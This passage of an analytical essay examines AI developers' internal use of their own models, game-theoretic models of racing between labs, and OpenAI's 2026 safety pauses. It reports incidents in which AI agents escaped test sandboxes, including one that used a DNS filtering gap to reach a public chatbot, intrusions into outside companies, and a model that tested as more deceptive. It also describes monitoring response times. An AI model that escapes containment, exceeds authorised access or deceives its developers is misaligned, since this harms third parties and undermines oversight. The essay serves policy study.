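The evidence from OpenAI is less direct. OpenAI's September *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. In November, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. METR used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Help from AI may be one cause, but the data can't separate its effect from that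 of better ideas or more computing power.

### Why internal use meets little resistance

An AI developer adopting its own model faces neither of the obstacles in Horowitz's theory, high cost and a threat to the organisation's elites. It does not have to write a requirement, compare bids or wait for next year's budget. Many of its engineers owe their standing to the technology, and few belong to a union that could block it. They are also programmers, the group that already lets agents run with the least checking.

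No outside body certifies a model before the developer's staff use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, but neither the act nor the code requires a developer to get a licence for internal use. The American government's review process is voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

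Outside pressure on AI developers has mostly concerned customers' access to models. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Such a request can widen the gap between the models a developer's staff use and those available to everyone else. The courts become involved only after an incident. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and asked a judge to order safeguards.

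Early internal use does help customers in one way, because a developer's staff run into a model's faults first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. The failures appeared during limited use by staff, before customers had the model. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then let some staff back in.

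That argument fails when the harm extends beyond the developer. In July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not decided to adopt those models, so caution about adoption could not have protected it.

### The racing model

Developers face few outside obstacles, so much depends on how careful they choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects that choice.

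In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

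Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by enmity, 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The other team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the other team, so it stays behind. If the leader were any safer, the other team would gain by overtaking. With a gap of only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

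The calculation changes when no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* then raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team has one chance in *n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas give the following risks when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 0.5.

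| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 19% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from recklessness. More knowledge of the teams' capabilities also usually makes it more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind will cut its precautions. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. And when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

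The percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and do not predict anything, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* or *e*.

### What the model leaves out

Real developers release a series of AI systems rather than competing once for a single prize, and a company that causes an accident can lose customers, face lawsuits or see its researchers resign. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out reputation, liability and regulators. They mention agreements between teams as a way out of the race but do not model them. In their model, the disaster also comes after the race ends, whereas OpenAI's agents caused trouble during testing.

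*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) challenges two assumptions of the original model. The first is that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, cutting corners helps a team less, and public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge because teams that know they are far apart compete less hard. The second is that only the winner's safety matters. If the losers' systems can also cause disasters, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

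Agreements can change the incentives without changing anyone's character. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. The pledge makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the example with a gap of 0.3, pledging half the profits to causes that both teams value as much as their own success would cut effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, making the gap large enough for the leader to choose complete safety. The pledge's weak point is enforcement, since a firm with enormous profits might also have the power to break its promise.

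In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, but real firms can watch each other and stop. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, while a firm that has stopped can keep earning from what it has built.

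If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends, at the latest, when the percentage gain in profit from advancing a little further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, even for a firm that assumes its rival is standing still. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 percent, a firm would continue if the added risk were 1 percent but stop if it were 4 percent, knowing that its rival would see this and stop too.

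The result depends on fast information and trust. Two firms may race until disaster is certain if each is slow to notice that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. Better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because a firm that can easily check on its rival is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, rival firms keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. If a disaster would hit everyone, a firm that holds back gives up the prize and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Which model is more accurate depends on whether a developer that stops can expect the others to notice and follow.

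### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written competition into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than anything in the racing model, in which developers cut safeguards without announcing it. But if several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful among them.

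In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Competition did not weaken all of the company's limits, since Anthropic kept its ban on fully autonomous weapons despite the Pentagon's threats at about the same time.

The Financial Times also reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when earlier testers had months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can check more cases in less time, but the failures of the long-task model in 2026 show that they can miss problems that appear only in extended use.

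### OpenAI's restraints in 2026

OpenAI stopped important work several times in a few months, which is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development for any model at that level, even one it doesn't plan to release.

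OpenAI had already halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited form of this work fairly quickly. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

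The September pause followed a smaller incident. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"), describes an agent that was supposed to look up information inside a sandbox. After failing to reach a search engine, the agent used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also abandoned the training run and planned a new one, even though the old run already penalised this kind of escape.

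A week after that incident, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

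| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-task model, by July | Failures during staff use | Not stated; limited access resumed by 20 July | Work on new tests and monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible "Critical" rating | Two weeks | Part of what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" |
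| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run, August | The same | Still on hold on 18 August | Delay to the run |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | 20 September to 1 October | An abandoned training run |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | A missed October release |

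OpenAI has not put a price on any of this. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the model activity it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a large ongoing overhead, though it does not apply to the company's whole computing budget. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running during the September pause, so the company kept its income from them.

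The pauses also made OpenAI quicker to react. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported that under the August procedure, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour after detection. In September the alert came within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. By November a control system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and work paused automatically if a model reached the internet.

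The same November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the most important change for internal adoption. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", so this is still more an aim than a working rule.

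For OpenAI's staff, these reviews are similar to the procurement and testing that slow other organisations. But they are deliberate safeguards, and OpenAI, which wants to use the model, also decides whether it passes.

### Why OpenAI stopped, and whether rivals followed

OpenAI stopped after specific failures, not because of a general worry about speed. Reputation, liability and staff may all have contributed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects the company's more cautious mood in September to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents breaking out of sandboxes. The racing model leaves out these forces, but it still allows for a pause, since a team with a big enough lead can choose complete safety without losing the race. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI believed it had such a lead.

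A shortage of computing power may also have made the August pause cheaper, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. In September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Nobody has shown that the shortage influenced the decision to pause.

Anthropic did not join the August pause and saw no need for one of its own, although it had also had accidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems because a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. The two companies affected learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. In response to these incidents rather than to OpenAI's pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and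 paused non-essential training.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now argues a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause hurt it competitively. The worry is reasonable, since the New York Stock Exchange lost most of its trading to faster rivals once its slowness was no longer protected. But OpenAI has a reason to emphasise the harm, and no outside estimate shows how far it fell behind.

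Both companies have since moved towards limits that others could share. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported. On 30 November, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes him as explaining that this prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one.

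Anthropic has pledged to delay internal adoption, the step that nothing outside the company slows. The delay lasts only two weeks, less than a quarter of the 60 days or more that Amodei also discusses, and the model can still do other work during that time.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared standards requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. They suggest perplexity as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. The racing models differ on whether publishing perplexity scores would help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two developers who learned they were nearly level would cut their precautions, while Emery and colleagues would expect this mainly if a small lead were decisive.

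Fudenberg and Koh's result depends instead on knowing whether a rival has really stopped. A perplexity score published after training does not show this, and rivals can't see whether Anthropic's researchers are using a new model on its tenth day. Outside inspectors could check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose staff examine models and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot appeared much more restrictive.
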